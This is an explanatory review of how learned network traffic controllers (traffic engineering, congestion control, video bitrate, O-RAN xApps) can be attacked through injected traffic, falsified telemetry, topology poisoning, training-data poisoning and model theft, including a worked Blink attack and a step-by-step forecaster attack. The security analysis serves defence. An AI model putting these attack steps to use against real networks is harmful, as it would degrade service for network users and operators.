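# Security of AI-driven network control: how a learned traffic controller can be attacked and how to test it

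## How a learned traffic controller works

A traffic controller in a data network sets the routes packets take, the rates at which computers send them and, in mobile networks, how much radio capacity each user gets. For decades engineers have made these choices with hand-written rules or optimisation software. Over roughly the past ten years researchers have also built learned controllers, which use a trained model, usually a neural network, to turn network measurements into control decisions. Anyone who can send traffic through the network or tamper with its measurements may be able to influence those decisions. The extent of that influence depends on what the controller measures, what it outputs and how often it acts.

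### The control loop

A learned traffic controller repeatedly measures the network, turns the measurements into the model's input, computes a decision and puts it into effect. This loop is older than machine learning. *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version in wide-area networks, the long-distance networks that join a cloud provider's datacentres. About every five minutes, a central controller collects traffic demands from the switches, predicts the next ones, runs an algorithm on the prediction, and installs forwarding rules on the switches. Choosing how to divide traffic among the paths of a network is called traffic engineering.

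The controller's measurements, or telemetry, give it only an estimate of recent traffic. Switches export sampled records of the flows that pass through them, and software adds these up into a traffic matrix, a table of how much traffic flows between each pair of sites. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) explains that for bulk transfers some providers instead install agents on the sending machines to report each application's demand to a broker. The controller's designers also have to choose which measurements go into the model, over how long a window and in what order, because most models accept only a fixed arrangement of numbers.

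For each pair of sites, traffic engineering sets the split ratios, which are the fractions of traffic sent down each of several precomputed paths. Computing these ratios takes time, and the network keeps using the old routes until the new rules are in place.

A controller's decisions affect its next measurements much more in some tasks than in others. In traffic engineering, the usual assumption is that they have almost no effect, because people request the same web pages whichever route the packets take. *TEAL* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) builds this assumption into its training method. A controller that sets sending rates has a stronger effect on its measurements, because sending faster fills queues, and the longer delay becomes part of the controller's next input.

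### Maximum link utilisation

To compare one split with another, engineers need a score. A common one is maximum link utilisation (MLU), the load of the most heavily used link divided by its capacity:

$$\text{MLU} = \max_{e} \frac{f_e}{c_e}$$

Here $c_e$ is the capacity of link $e$ and $f_e$ is its load. Each path through the link adds to this load the demand between the two sites it connects, times the fraction of that demand that the split sends down the path. Operators want a low MLU because spare capacity absorbs failures and sudden spikes in traffic. If the MLU is above 1, the routing has assigned at least one link more traffic than it can carry, and packets queue up or get lost.

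In an invented example, two parallel links with capacities of 10 and 5 gigabits per second (Gb/s) must together carry 12 Gb/s. An even split puts 6 Gb/s on each, which loads the smaller link to 1.2 times its capacity. The best split puts 8 Gb/s on the larger link and 4 Gb/s on the smaller, so both run at 0.8 times capacity. Moving any traffic from one link to the other would then raise the maximum link utilization (MLU).

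In this example the controller needs no forecast, because two thirds of the traffic belongs on the larger link whether the total is 12 Gb/s or 3 Gb/s. Forecasts start to matter when several demands compete for the same links. In a small example from Perry and colleagues, sites A and B both send traffic to D, either directly or through C, and every link has capacity 1. In each interval a coin toss gives one site a demand of 5/3 and the other 5/6. A forecaster that minimises squared error predicts the average, 5/4 for each. The best routing for that forecast sends two thirds of each site's traffic directly, which loads the direct link of the site with the larger demand to about 1.11. Sending 60 per cent directly from both sites gives an MLU of exactly 1 in either case, so even the most accurate single forecast leads to worse routing than necessary.

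### Two designs for traffic engineering

DOTE (Direct Optimization for Traffic Engineering), built by Perry and colleagues, therefore drops the forecast. Its neural network takes the 12 most recent traffic matrices and outputs the split ratios for every pair of sites at once. The network is plain, with five fully connected layers of 128 neurons each, and most of the ingenuity is in the training signal. For any stretch of historical traffic, the developers know what demand came next, so they can compute the MLU that the model's splits would have produced. They can also compute how a small change to each of the model's weights would have raised or lowered that MLU. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the MLU, across tens of thousands of traffic snapshots.

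Expected MLU is a convex function of the split ratios, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Perry and colleagues use this to prove that an idealised DOTE, with a perfectly flexible model and unlimited data, can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. Their analysis also assumes that any sequence of traffic matrices is as likely in operation as it was in the training data. They call this assumption fundamental to any data-driven approach, but it describes ordinary traffic, and an attacker has no reason to follow it.

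Teal addresses the same task with a more complex method that includes reinforcement learning, which Perry and colleagues consider overkill here. Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule by trial and error. At each step, a program observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the rule to increase the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

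Teal starts with a graph neural network, a model whose units correspond to the parts of a network and pass numbers to their neighbours. Each link has a unit that initially holds the link's capacity, and each candidate path has a unit that initially holds the demand that might use the path. A link's unit and a path's unit exchange numbers if the path crosses the link. After six layers of these exchanges, each path has six numbers that reflect the competition for its links. A second, very small neural network then takes the numbers for a demand's four candidate paths and outputs four split ratios, which set the share of the demand sent along each path.

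This second network handles each demand separately, which keeps it small but gives it no information about how the other demands are being split. The developers therefore train it to coordinate the splits by simulating their combined effect and using the network-wide result, such as the total traffic delivered, as the reward. A neural network still cannot guarantee that its splits respect link capacities, so Teal finishes with two to five rounds of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a conventional optimisation method that shifts traffic away from overfilled links. So few rounds reduce the capacity violations but may not eliminate them.

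### Controllers at the sender, the video player and the base station

Congestion control instead runs on the sending computer and works on a much shorter time scale. Each sender limits how much data it can have in flight before the receiver acknowledges it. This limit is called the congestion window. *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control* (Yen, Abbasloo and Chao, 2023) introduced Sage, a learned controller that adjusts the window at short regular intervals. Its input is 69 numbers that describe delay, throughput and loss, computed over three time spans. Its output is the ratio of the new congestion window to the old one.

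To train Sage, Yen and colleagues ran 13 existing congestion-control algorithms in more than 1,000 emulated network settings, logged over 60 million data points, and applied reinforcement learning to the logs. Sage itself sent no packets during training. If a flow has a link to itself, the reward rises with throughput and falls with loss and delay. If it shares the link with Cubic, the default algorithm on most platforms, the reward peaks when Sage takes exactly its fair share. Other designs leave part of the job to conventional code. *CCLab* (2026) describes Orca as a hybrid in which a learned agent periodically adjusts the window inside a standard TCP framework.

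Video players make a related choice. Streaming services cut a video into chunks of a few seconds and store each chunk at several qualities, and the player picks one quality per chunk. Pensieve, described in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017), makes this choice about every four seconds. Its inputs are the throughput and download times of the last eight chunks, the available sizes of the next chunk, the amount of video in the player's buffer, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate it chose. It outputs one of the available bitrates, which in the main tests were six levels from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. The reward is picture quality minus penalties for stalls and abrupt changes in quality. In the version Mao and colleagues built, the model runs on a server, and the player sends the measurements with each request.

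The remaining kind runs in mobile networks. O-RAN, an open architecture for mobile radio networks, lets an operator install third-party control programs called xApps. An xApp receives reports from base stations and phones, such as signal quality, load and throughput. It outputs settings, such as the share of radio resources each class of service gets or which cell should serve a particular phone. Its control loop takes between ten milliseconds and a second. Some xApps use a learned model, while others contain only hand-written rules.

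### Training, decision time and retraining

These systems do most of their learning away from live traffic. Pensieve's developers trained it in a simulator that could run through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes. Yen and colleagues trained Sage for seven days on a single graphics processor, then stopped updating the model before trying it on the Internet. Teal takes about a week to train for a large network.

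The model's weights don't change while it is making decisions. For Microsoft's wide-area network, DOTE took ten hours to train. It then produced a configuration in 0.2 seconds, compared with one second for a linear-programming solver, the conventional tool for this job.

Learned controllers are retrained because traffic patterns change and networks grow. Perry and colleagues propose training a replacement in the background on recent traffic and swapping it in periodically, and they report that a model still performed well weeks after training. Xu and colleagues retrain Teal whenever the operator permanently adds a site or a link, which takes six to ten hours. In both systems, the traffic a network carries now helps shape a later version of its controller.

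Failed links are fairly easy to handle without retraining. DOTE, for example, divides the affected traffic among the surviving paths in proportion to their existing shares. Changes to the network's layout or its set of paths are harder to handle. *Geminet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they alter the length and meaning of DOTE's input and output, which makes the existing model unusable immediately. The operator then has to use a slower solver until retraining finishes, and real networks can go through tens of such changes in a few weeks.

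Much of the newer work on learned traffic engineering is meant to avoid this. Geminet's model learns how to improve a split by one step, given quantities such as link utilisation, and the controller applies that step repeatedly. The step is the same for every network. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Geminet handled changing networks as well as HARP, an earlier learned system designed for that purpose. On large networks it needed less than 10 gibibytes of memory for training, while HARP needed more than 80. *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to reproduce the intermediate steps of a classical solver on small networks. The model then stayed within 3 per cent of the optimum on networks with 2 to 20 times as many sites as the largest in training. If results like these hold up in operation,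 one model could serve many networks for a long time with little retraining, and any weakness in the learned step would presumably persist across those networks too.

New designs are still appearing. *LMTE* (2026) applies language models to wide-area traffic engineering. *Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) learns congestion control from existing protocols, as Sage does, but uses online reinforcement learning, so it trains on new interaction with a network and not only on logs.

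### What learning adds and what it changes

The clearest gain is speed on very large networks. Xu and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 5.5 hours to allocate a single traffic matrix on a network of 1,739 sites, while Teal took just under a second. On a network of 754 sites, the solver took 585 seconds, nearly twice the length of the five-minute cycle. Its answers were optimal but arrived late, so the network kept using old routes and satisfied 87.2 per cent of demand, compared with 90.6 per cent with Teal. On small networks, the solver finishes within a second, so this advantage disappears.

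The argument is also weaker than it was in 2022, because conventional methods have become faster. Ghavidel and colleagues' system, which has no learned model, spreads the optimisation across the switches and starts recomputing as soon as one of them detects a change in demand. On an emulated network of about 750 sites, it gets near the optimum within seconds.

The other gain, from using past patterns, looks more durable. Traffic between Microsoft's datacentres is fairly steady, but Perry and colleagues found that customer demand could exceed 100 times its average for extended stretches, which makes it almost impossible to forecast. A model trained directly on outcomes can instead choose splits that work well for most of the demand that tends to follow a given history. DOTE performed almost as well as a hypothetical controller with perfect knowledge of future demand, and *Learning to Flow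 (Between Datacenters)* (2026) still gives the same reasons for learning configurations directly.

An operator who adopts a learned controller gives up a decision rule that somebody wrote down. A linear program has an explicit goal and constraints, and its answer is the best one under them for a given traffic matrix, though a wrong matrix will lead to a wrong answer here too. The developers of a learned controller write the reward and the training set-up, then have to run experiments to find out what rule it learned. Yen and colleagues noticed only afterwards that Sage seemed to probe for spare capacity roughly every five seconds, and they warn against taking even that as an exact description of its policy.

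A learned controller can also behave badly in ways no one designed. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) traces Sage's response to a sudden drop in link capacity from 150 to 5 megabits per second. Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11, which is a reasonable first reaction. But the window took more than nine seconds to return to half its earlier size, and throughput stayed far below what the path could support.

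The rule also depends on the training data in ways that are hard to predict. Yen and colleagues retrained Sage on logs from only the two best-ranked of the 13 algorithms, with the same number of data points, and got a worse controller than the one trained on all 13. More training does not reliably help either. After they retrained the hybrid Orca for seven days on Sage's wider set of network conditions and rewards, it was among the best performers in 6.8 per cent of the scenarios with a single flow on a link, down from 33.5 per cent.

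## Who could attack it, and through which inputs

In conventional routing, routers work out paths by exchanging messages, and customers' traffic doesn't affect the result. An attacker who wants to change a route therefore needs access to the control plane, the part of a network that decides where traffic goes, and not just the data plane, which carries the traffic. Attackers sometimes reach the control plane, for example by announcing false routes between Internet providers, but few people have access to a router that can do this.

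*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach et al., 2019) argues that once a network chooses routes according to the traffic it carries, anyone who can send traffic has some influence over those routes. The paper compares this with the telephone system of the 1960s, which carried its control tones on the same line as the caller's voice. People built devices that reproduced the tones and made free long-distance calls, until the phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel.

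The separation in computer networks was already incomplete. Since the late 1980s, TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers and web pages, has adjusted its sending rate in response to signs of congestion such as lost packets. A cloud provider that recomputes routes every five minutes from a measured traffic matrix also reacts to traffic, whether it uses a solver or a neural network.

### Three attackers and two targets

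Meier and colleagues distinguish attackers by their privileges. A host attacker controls one or more computers attached to the network and can manipulate what they send and receive. A man in the middle has taken over one or more links and can record, modify, delay, drop or add packets there, but can't break encryption. An operator attacker can do all this anywhere in the network and can also change its configuration, perhaps after tricking an employee into revealing a password.

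The host attacker is the easiest of these to underestimate. In a public cloud, an attacker can get this position just by renting a machine.

Encryption only partly protects a controller from a man in the middle, because controllers mostly read delay, loss, packet headers and traffic volumes, and someone who controls a link can change many of these without reading the content. The interference can also be hard to trace. *Order P4-66* (Kassing, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) found that attackers who had gained control of programmable network devices could degrade application performance by orders of magnitude while evading diagnosis.

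Meier and colleagues assume that every attacker knows the system's code and parameter values and lacks only secrets such as cryptographic keys. This cautious assumption is standard in security because designs tend to leak. It gives attackers of a learned controller a lot of information, because the parameter values include every weight of the neural network.

Attacks can target the network infrastructure or the endpoints. An attack on the infrastructure, the devices that forward traffic, can send packets down slow or monitored paths or cut off a destination. The endpoints are the computers at the edge of the network and the applications on them, such as video players and congestion controllers. An attack on an endpoint can reduce its throughput or mislead an engineer looking for the fault. Traceroute, a common diagnostic tool, reconstructs a path from unauthenticated replies, so an attacker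 who rewrites them controls which path the engineer sees.

### Entry points for a learned controller

Attacks can also come through a learned controller's suppliers, some of which have more access than any outsider. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) lists these suppliers for O-RAN. An application's developer controls only that application, but it may be the one that collects data, trains the model or serves its predictions. A supplier of the hardware or the container software, which runs each application in its own compartment, can reach everything that runs on it. A company that provides training data or a finished model controls what the model learned. A supplier doesn't have to be hostile, since an outsider can break into one and use its access, as happened with the software company SolarWinds.

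The table lists six ways to attack the controller and uses two terms that recur below. Injected traffic means real packets that an attacker sends to change what the controller measures and decides. Falsified telemetry means altered measurements that misreport the state of the network.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Effect on the controller | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected traffic | One or more hosts, rented or hijacked | It correctly measures a load that exists only to steer it | Congestion for others, diversion to a watched path, or a better route than other tenants get |
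| User reports | Phones, players or other clients whose reports the controller trusts | It makes decisions for many users from a few false reports | Poor service and lost revenue for a provider, or better service for the attacker |
| Measurements in transit | A link or switch on the path, or the system that collects telemetry | It responds to delay and loss that the attacker caused, or to falsified telemetry | Diversion to a watched path, or congestion |
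| Topology data | A host, switch, control application or second controller, depending on the method | It plans routes over links that do not exist | Eavesdropping, avoiding a monitoring device, or loss of traffic |
| Training records | Write access to the stored data, or the ability to send traffic that the operator will log and train on | A later version makes worse decisions, either generally or in chosen situations | Lasting congestion, cost or advantage |
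| Model file | A position at the model's supplier or on the platform that stores it | With a copy, the attacker can search for weak inputs offline; with write access, the attacker can replace the decision rule | Any of the above, or theft of the model |

Injected traffic and falsified telemetry require different defences. Authentication can show that a measurement came from a particular switch and wasn't changed in transit. It doesn't protect against injected traffic, because in that attack every measurement is accurate.

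An attacker on the path can also influence a controller by delaying or dropping packets, without altering any stored measurements. Google's Espresso passively measures how well each path performs and sends traffic along the best one. Meier and colleagues point out that an attacker could make Espresso switch paths by delaying packets on one of them. RON, an older system that routes around poorly performing paths, sends its own probe packets, which an attacker could drop or delay.

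User reports matter most in mobile networks, where what a phone reports about its signal helps determine which cell serves it. In one of Habler and colleagues' scenarios, the model wrongly predicts that one cell is best for every phone and assigns them all to it. That would overload the cell without anyone sending much extra traffic.

Attacks on topology data predate learned traffic engineering and have been studied separately in software-defined networks, where a central controller programs the switches. To find out which switches are connected, the controller has one switch send out a discovery packet and notes which switch returns it to the controller. *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (2015) presented attacks on the resulting view of the network. *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks* (Skowyra, Xu and colleagues) explains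 that attackers can use such methods to impersonate a computer or fake a link between switches, and then monitor, corrupt or drop the traffic.

The access required depends on the method. *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (2026) distinguishes four:

- A malicious host or switch can forge a discovery packet.
- A malicious host can store a genuine one and replay it to another switch.
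- A malicious switch can intercept one and relay it elsewhere.
- A malicious application or fellow controller can install forwarding rules that send discovery packets the wrong way.

*Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (2024) describes Marionette, a tool that adds false links to a controller's view of the network. It uses reinforcement learning to work out the rules an attacker needs. The attack succeeded against nine discovery protocols and five controllers, and the defences of the time did not detect the false links.

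A learned controller that takes the network's layout as an input has this problem too. In Teal, for example, one false link would affect the traffic splits for every demand whose candidate paths compete with it for traffic, but only after the operator had accepted the link as a permanent change and retrained the model.

### Blink, worked through

The clearest calculation in this literature concerns *Blink* (Holterbach, Costa Molero and colleagues, 2019), a system with no neural network. After a distant path fails, conventional routing can keep sending traffic along it for hundreds of seconds. Blink reacts faster because it monitors the traffic itself. When a path breaks, senders stop receiving acknowledgements and retransmit their packets, so a burst of retransmissions suggests a failure. For each block of destination addresses, Blink monitors a small sample of flows, typically 64. If half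 of them retransmit, it moves that block's traffic to a different next hop.

Retransmissions are easy to fake, so the attacker's main difficulty is getting 32 malicious flows into the sample. Blink hashes each flow's addresses and ports to assign it to one of 64 slots, and each slot holds one flow at a time. When that flow ends or sends no packets for two seconds, the slot takes another. Blink also clears all the slots every 8.5 minutes. Ordinary flows come and go, but the attacker can keep malicious flows active, so each one that gets a slot stays there until the next reset.

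Let $q$ be the malicious share of flows and $t_R$ the average time that a legitimate flow stays in a slot. Over $t$ seconds, a slot with legitimate flows changes hands about $t/t_R$ times, and each newcomer is legitimate with probability $1-q$. The probability that a malicious flow holds the slot by time $t$ is therefore

$$p = 1-(1-q)^{t/t_R}$$

Meier and colleagues treat the slots as independent, so the number of malicious flows in the sample follows a binomial distribution with mean $64p$. They took $t_R = 8.37$ seconds from one destination in a recorded traffic trace and set $q = 0.0525$. They also ran 50 simulations of Blink on an emulated network, using 2,000 legitimate flows and 105 malicious ones. They write that half of the sample was malicious after about 200 seconds, as the theory predicted, but the caption of their graph gives an average of 172 seconds.

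The printed formula gives a shorter time than either. The expected number of malicious flows reaches 32 when $p = 1/2$, which happens at

$$t = t_R \, \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-q)} = 8.37 \times 12.85 \approx 108 \text{ seconds}$$

At 172 seconds, the formula predicts about 43 malicious flows. An ordinary stricter standard of success can't explain the caption's figure either, because the formula gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of holding at least 32 slots after about 140 seconds. The stated $q$ is slightly wrong, since 105 flows are 5.25 per cent of the 2,000 legitimate flows but 4.99 per cent of all 2,105, but correcting it only moves the answer to 113 seconds. To get 172 seconds with the stated $q$, legitimate flows would have to keep their slots for 13.4 seconds on average.

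The paper doesn't account for this difference, so the speed of the attack is uncertain by almost a factor of two. The attack would still work, because even 200 seconds is well within the 510 seconds between resets. The formula also implies that an attacker with just over 1 per cent of the flows would, on average, reach 32 slots right before the reset. If the sample fills as slowly as the text reports, the attacker would need about 2 per cent.

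Meier and colleagues consider 5 per cent of the traffic to a popular destination substantial but within reach of a small botnet, a group of hijacked computers. The attacker's share of the data could be smaller, because the calculation counts flows and one packet every couple of seconds keeps a flow active. However, flows that send so rarely may take longer to enter the sample. The attacker doesn't have to open a connection to the destination, since the packets only have to pass through the router that runs Blink.

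Once the attacker's flows occupy 32 slots, the attacker sends retransmissions on them and Blink reroutes the traffic. If the new path is slower, everyone who uses that destination gets worse service. To read or tamper with the traffic, the attacker must also be on the new path, and Blink may choose a next hop that doesn't lead to the attacker.

### Pytheas and PCC

Meier and colleagues derived their attacks on Pytheas and PCC, the other two systems they discuss at length, from how those systems work. They ran no experiments on either.

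Pytheas improves video streaming by pooling quality reports from each viewer's client. It groups similar sessions, such as those from the same Internet provider and location, tries different options on each group, and then favours whichever does best. An attacker who controls several clients in a group can submit false reports of poor quality, and the resulting decision applies to everyone in the group. Finding the right group shouldn't be hard, because membership usually depends on public facts such as a computer's address range.

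A few false reports could redirect a whole group of viewers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group streams from site A, whose true score is 80 out of 100, while site B scores 75, and the system compares simple averages. If 7 per cent of A's viewers falsely report zero, A's average falls to 74.4 and the entire group moves to B. The attack works because the two scores are close, and with a gap of 40 points the same false reports would not move the group. Finding out what share of clients an attacker would need against Pytheas requires an experiment on its actual decision rule.

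A man in the middle could get a similar result with honest clients by dropping some of their packets. The attacker could also push whole groups of viewers onto the same servers and overload them by slowing traffic to one content site and speeding it up to others. Meier and colleagues add that the harm could outlast the attack. When Google deliberately slowed its search results, users searched less, and this effect partly persisted after the speed returned to normal.

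PCC is a congestion controller that sets its sending rate by running small trials, rather than by a fixed rule such as halving the rate after a loss. It sends slightly faster and then slightly slower than its current rate, scores each trial on throughput and loss, and moves in the direction that scored better. A man in the middle who knows the scoring formula can drop just enough packets to make both directions score about the same. PCC then repeats the trial with a larger difference in rate, up to a limit of 5 per cent. Under a sustained attack, the flow keeps swinging by up to 5 per cent either side of its current rate instead of settling.

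For one flow, this is a nuisance. Meier and colleagues suggest that an attacker could cause sizeable swings in a destination's total traffic by doing this to many of its flows, but the flows would have to speed up and slow down together. If 1,000 equal flows each swing by 5 per cent at unrelated moments, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically varies by less than 0.2 per cent. The attack shouldn't count as a serious threat to the destination until someone shows that an attacker can synchronise the flows.

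### What learning adds

Blink counts retransmissions, Pytheas keeps whichever option scores best, and PCC compares two sending rates. None of these systems is a neural network, though *CCLab* classes PCC Vivace, a later member of the PCC family, as learning-based because it continually updates its rate from measured results. All three are exposed because they act on signals that outsiders can produce, and outsiders could still produce those signals if engineers replaced the rule with a neural network.

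Going back to a conventional solver wouldn't remove this exposure either. An attacker can send heavy traffic during one five-minute interval and stop in the next, leaving even a perfect solver with routes installed for traffic that has stopped. The damage due to learning is the regret, which is how much worse the learned controller does than the best possible decision under the same conditions. A test that reports only total congestion doesn't separate regret from the damage that a perfect solver would also suffer.

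The learned part may even be less fragile than what it replaces. In *CCLab*, a program trained to degrade performance varied a link's bandwidth within set limits. Performance fell by 12 per cent for Orca and 7 per cent for Canopy, both learned congestion controllers, and by 17 to 30 per cent for four hand-designed ones. Two learned controllers are a small sample, and Canopy's developers built formal checks of robustness into its training. The program could also have missed worse conditions for any of the six. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a neural network is always more fragile.

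With a neural network, designers and attackers can no longer find the weak spots by reading the rule. A designer can work out the attack on Blink with pen and paper from the number of slots, the threshold of one half and the two-second timeout, and can then change those numbers or add a check. A trained model's weights don't show its weak spots in this way, so both sides have to search by testing. The defender has to worry about every region of inputs where the model behaves badly, because an attacker needs to find only one.

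Some of these regions may lie very close to ordinary inputs. In *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum*, Usama, Qadir and colleagues (2019) trained models to recognise denial-of-service traffic from 118 features, then slightly altered 2 of them. One model, a support vector machine, then recognised less than 1 per cent of the altered examples. These models only label traffic, and Usama and colleagues leave attacks on reinforcement-learning control to future work. They also gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and changed the features directly.

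An attacker may not be able to send packets that produce those exact feature values. An input is realisable if a stated attacker could produce it in a real network, given the attacker's access and the physics of links and queues. For example, a host that sends more packets will usually lengthen the queues too, so it can't choose the load and the delay independently. Even a small change to a table of feature values may not correspond to any traffic the network could carry.

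An attacker can make their influence last by affecting the traffic a controller is trained on. Meier and colleagues divide a data-driven system into its algorithm and its state, the measurements it currently holds. They say that hosts and men in the middle can manipulate the state, while only an operator can manipulate the algorithm. This division fits Blink, which discards its whole sample every 8.5 minutes. It fits DOTE and Teal less well, because retraining on past traffic lets an attacker with only a rented machine slightly influence the algorithm itself.

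This influence is far weaker than the direct access to the records that Habler and colleagues assume for training-data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data from which a model learns. An attacker who can only send packets must find ones that still have the intended effect after the network has sampled them and added them up with everyone else's. A supplier who trains the model does not face this difficulty and could plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

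An attacker can also copy a learned model and practise on the copy. Usama and colleagues mention stealing a model by querying it repeatedly and recording its outputs. Habler and colleagues describe a method that needs less access, in which the attacker trains a substitute on similar data, finds inputs that mislead it, and tries them on the real model. This often works even when the two models have different designs. With a copy of a neural network, the attacker can run millions of trials without sending suspicious packets over the live network. A copy adds little when the target is Blink, because an attacker can already work out the attack from its published rule.

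Some controllers are much easier for an attacker to copy than others. A congestion controller such as Sage runs on the sender's own computer, so anyone with the software has the model. An attacker with a phone on a mobile network can at least see which cell it ends up in, and an xApp that decides once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. A traffic-engineering controller that acts every five minutes makes only 288, and an attacker with a rented machine can observe only indirect signs of them, such as a change in delay. Stealing the model file or training a substitute looks more practical here than repeated querying. A stolen copy would be more useful to the attacker if the controller used a design such as Geminet, which applies the same learned step on every network.

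## Experiments that inject traffic or falsify measurements

An attacker who has a copy of a neural network can calculate which small change to its inputs will affect its output the most. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of calculation to attack an xApp that allocates radio capacity in a mobile network. It reports that users' data rates fell by up to 40 per cent and packet delivery by 77.74 per cent, but the first figure comes from heavily rounded numbers and the second is an arithmetic mistake.

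### Radio allocation in O-RAN

The xApp's model assigns resource blocks, the smallest units of radio capacity that a base station can give a user. It learned by reinforcement learning from 89 hours of data from Colosseum, a large emulator of wireless networks. Ergu and colleagues ran the trained model in a simulation of a crowded urban area with 4 base stations and 40 users. The users were in three service classes: video, sensors, and low-latency uses such as messages between vehicles.

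The assumed attacker controls some phones, builds fake ones from programmable radios, or jams the signal. The base station then measures a false level of noise or signal power, so the model allocates capacity badly. The attacker is also assumed to know the model's structure, weights and training data.

The experiment covered only the last part of this chain. A program changed the model's input values directly, by at most 0.01 each, and no device transmitted a misleading signal. The paper's pseudocode alters channel measurements, which a phone can influence. But the text also describes altering the model's whole input, which includes the base station's transmission power and the length of its data queues. A phone can't set those freely, so it is unclear whether a real attack could produce the altered inputs.

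To find the changes, the program calculates how the model's output responds to each input, then shifts every input slightly in the more harmful direction. It repeats this process until the decision changes, up to 1,000 times. Ergu and colleagues compared this with no attack and with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that takes a single step. The table gives the data rates they report, in megabits per second, with the percentage falls recalculated from those rates.

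| Service | No attack | One-step attack | Repeated attack | Fall under repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 | 30% |
| Sensors | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Low latency | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 40% |

The 40 per cent fall is in the low-latency class, where the rates are so small that rounding strongly affects the percentage. A printed drop from 0.05 to 0.03 could be anything from 22 to 55 per cent before rounding. For sensors, the paper reports falls of 26 per cent under the one-step attack and 22 per cent under the repeated one, but the printed rates allow a fall of at most 21 per cent, even after accounting for rounding. The video figure is more dependable. The paper also gives data rates for 10, 20, 30 and 40 users, and these fell by 25 to 29 per cent.

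The packet-delivery figure is the share of attempts to allocate a resource block that succeeded, not a count of packets. The attack reduced it from 82.58 to 22.26 per cent, a drop of 60 percentage points, or 73 per cent of the original level. Ergu and colleagues calculated the drop as 77.74 per cent by subtracting 22.26 from 100, as if every attempt had succeeded before the attack.

Other numbers in the same results are hard to reconcile. Successful allocations fell by 82 per cent, from 52,511 to 9,473, yet the rate for video users, who account for most of the data, fell by only 30 per cent. Dividing successes by success rates also gives about 63,600 attempts without the attack and 42,600 with it. Either the attack reduced the number of attempts or the two runs had different workloads, and the paper doesn't say which.

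The experiment did not test random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the attacker's calculation. The one-step attack is a partial substitute. It used the same limit of 0.01 and left the success rate almost unchanged, at 82.01 per cent, so not every disturbance that small makes the model fail badly. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this model behaves badly on some inputs very close to ordinary ones, but much weaker evidence that someone with a few phones could produce those inputs.

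### Capacity forecasting

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil give their attacker more realistic limits. The attacker targets a neural network based on DeepCog, an existing design that forecasts how much capacity a mobile cell will need next. The attacker can't change measurements that the forecaster has already received, doesn't know future traffic, and has to act before the current measurement interval ends.

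This attacker doesn't need the model's weights. Mobile networks send some control messages unencrypted, and someone nearby with a programmable radio can use them to work out a cell's total traffic. The attacker can also query the forecaster, or a substitute trained on the observed traffic, to see what it would predict. To change the measured load, the attacker sends extra traffic from their own devices or disconnects devices that had been sending steadily.

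In each interval, the attack has four steps:

1. Estimate the cell's traffic in the next interval.
2. Query the forecaster three times, using the current load as it is, with a fixed amount added, and with the same amount removed.
3. Compare each answer with the estimate and calculate the operator's cost.
4. Make the change that costs the operator most, or do nothing if neither change would raise the cost.

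The cost is lopsided because running short of capacity can break a service-level agreement, a contract that promises customers a certain quality. Let $z$ be the forecast capacity minus the actual demand, on a scale where the highest traffic in the training data is 1. With the settings used in the experiment, the cost is

$$C(z)=\begin{cases}1-0.1z & \text{if } z\le 0\\ 1-10z & \text{if } 0<z\le 0.1\\ z-0.1 & \text{if } z>0.1\end{cases}$$

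The cost is zero when the forecast leaves a margin of exactly 0.1. It rises slowly as the margin grows beyond that and very steeply as the margin shrinks. Suppose an attacker can change a forecast by 0.06. If the margin was 0.3, the attacker does the most harm by raising the forecast, which increases the cost from 0.2 to 0.26. If the margin was 0.05, lowering the forecast by the same amount causes a shortage and doubles the cost from 0.5 to 1.

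Miermont and colleagues replayed traffic recorded every ten minutes from 25 cells in central Milan and every hour from 30 cells in a dataset published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They compared the attack with no attack and with changes of the same size in a random direction. The attack did more damage than the random changes on both datasets.

With changes equal to 10 per cent of peak traffic and fairly accurate estimates of future load, the average cost in the Milan data rose from 0.13 to 0.31, and the share of forecasts that fell short of demand rose from 2.9 to 10.5 per cent. In the ITU data, the average cost rose from 0.13 to 0.23, and the share of forecasts that fell short rose from 2.3 to 4.4 per cent.

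The attack changed the Milan forecasts by 21 per cent on average, not much more than the 17 per cent for the ITU forecasts. But more of the Milan forecasts had a thin margin to begin with, so a similar change caused more shortages. An operator who had looked only at the average cost before the attack would have thought the two sets of forecasting models equally good.

The damage didn't last long once the attack stopped. Each forecast uses the last six measurements, so the final altered value affects six forecasts, which cover an hour in Milan, and then drops out of the input. The harm was greatest in the next forecast, still noticeable in the one after, and then faded. Miermont and colleagues had designed the attack to damage only the next forecast, and they expect an attack aimed at several forecasts to spread its harm more evenly.

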